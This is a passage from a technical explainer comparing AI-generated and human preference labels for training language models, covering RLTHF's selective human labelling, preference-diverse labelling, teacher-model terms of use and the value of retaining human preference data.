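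Reward models trained on the AI labels nevertheless predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels. They matched 74% of held-out human choices on summaries and 68% on helpful dialogue, compared with 79% and 76%. Part of this gap may come from reward models learning the habits of the particular annotators, which can improve their predictions without leading to better answers. The final comparisons may also have been too coarse to detect smaller losses.

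Lee and colleagues also trained on both kinds of label for summaries, but this did no better than human labels alone. Their results apply to a judge that reads both answers. They provide little evidence about source labels, which would have been meaningless for many of these pairs because the same model could have written both answers.

### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

Mixing the two kinds of label may work better if people label the pairs that a judge is likely to get wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, proposed a way to find them. (They are a different group from the one that developed CPO.) Their method works as follows:

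1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model learns from its labels.
2. The reward model scores the same pairs. Most of its scores agree with GPT-4o's labels, but some pairs go against the general pattern it has learned.
3. The method reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, and people label the next most doubtful pairs.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each counted several times, and on the AI labels that looked most reliable. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

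The last reward model labels the whole dataset for DPO. Xu and colleagues used this method to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. People labelled 6% of the pairs for Anthropic's dialogue data and 7% for TL;DR. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained model's responses to those of the model before DPO.

| Labels | Anthropic-HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
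| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human, as originally collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

Human labels achieved much more on carefully chosen pairs than the same number did on random pairs. On PLaD's prompts, human labels for 7% of the pairs would cost about \$2,600 at Google Cloud's 2023 price, compared with \$37,500 for all of them.

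The 6% and 7% figures are probably optimistic because Xu and colleagues collected no new human labels for the experiment. They trained a reward model on all the existing human labels, reversed the 20% to 25% it disagreed with, and treated the result as correct. This made their simulated annotators unusually consistent, in a way that another reward model could easily learn. Cleaning the labels also required the complete set of human labels that the method is meant to make unnecessary.

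In the last row of the table, the original human labels beat GPT-4o's by only 1.8 points on dialogue and 0.2 on summaries. With 4,000 test prompts, the standard error of such a difference is about 1.1 points, so neither result is clearly more than chance. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' findings and suggests that ordinary crowd labels often add little to a good judge's labels.

Human labels may be more useful where preferences vary. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, simulated users with different tastes and had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model predict which answer each would prefer. Three larger models then estimated where those predictions were most likely to be wrong. The method used the true label for 20% of the comparisons, giving priority to a chosen group and to users whose tastes the small model predicted badly. The trained model closed 75%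 to 86% of the gap between using only AI labels and using only true ones, while two other ways of choosing the comparisons closed 40% to 59%. The advantage over the better of these two was at most about half a point on a 100-point scale of predictive accuracy.

None of these trials started from source labels. The method in *RLTHF* would probably work badly with them because, like filtering by loss, it would tend to flag teacher answers that don't sound like the teacher. A more promising approach would be to have an independent judge read the pairs, then have people label some of those where it clearly prefers the student's answer. That would cost more than using source labels alone, but far less than having people label everything.

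### Terms of use and the loss of human data

Besides the price of labels, developers need to consider the teacher's terms of use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all had terms that restrict customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models. A developer whose student might count as a competitor could need permission or a different teacher. Replacing source labels with human ones doesn't avoid the restriction, because it applies to the teacher's text. A judge's verdicts are also model output, so using a commercial judge can bring in a second company's terms. Open-weight models avoid many of these problems, although some of their licences have conditions too.

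Human labels can also come with restrictions. Lambert warns that data companies' standard contracts often forbid customers from releasing what they make with the data. As of 2026, he knows of no open model released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The leading companies treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

Developers who stop collecting human labels also lose a record of what people prefer. A source label adds nothing to that record, because anyone who knows which model wrote each answer can reconstruct the label. Human comparisons remain useful for years. The labels that Anthropic published in 2022 helped to train the reward model in PLaD, and Lee and colleagues and Xu and colleagues also used them to compare human labels with AI labels without hiring annotators to label new training pairs. A judge's labels are a weaker substitute, because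 they match some people's preferences less accurately than others', and average accuracy can hide how poorly they match some people's.

Keeping some of this record need not be expensive. At Lambert's lower price, spot-checking 200 pairs would cost about \$200, and a developer could reuse the labels to test a judge before relying on it.
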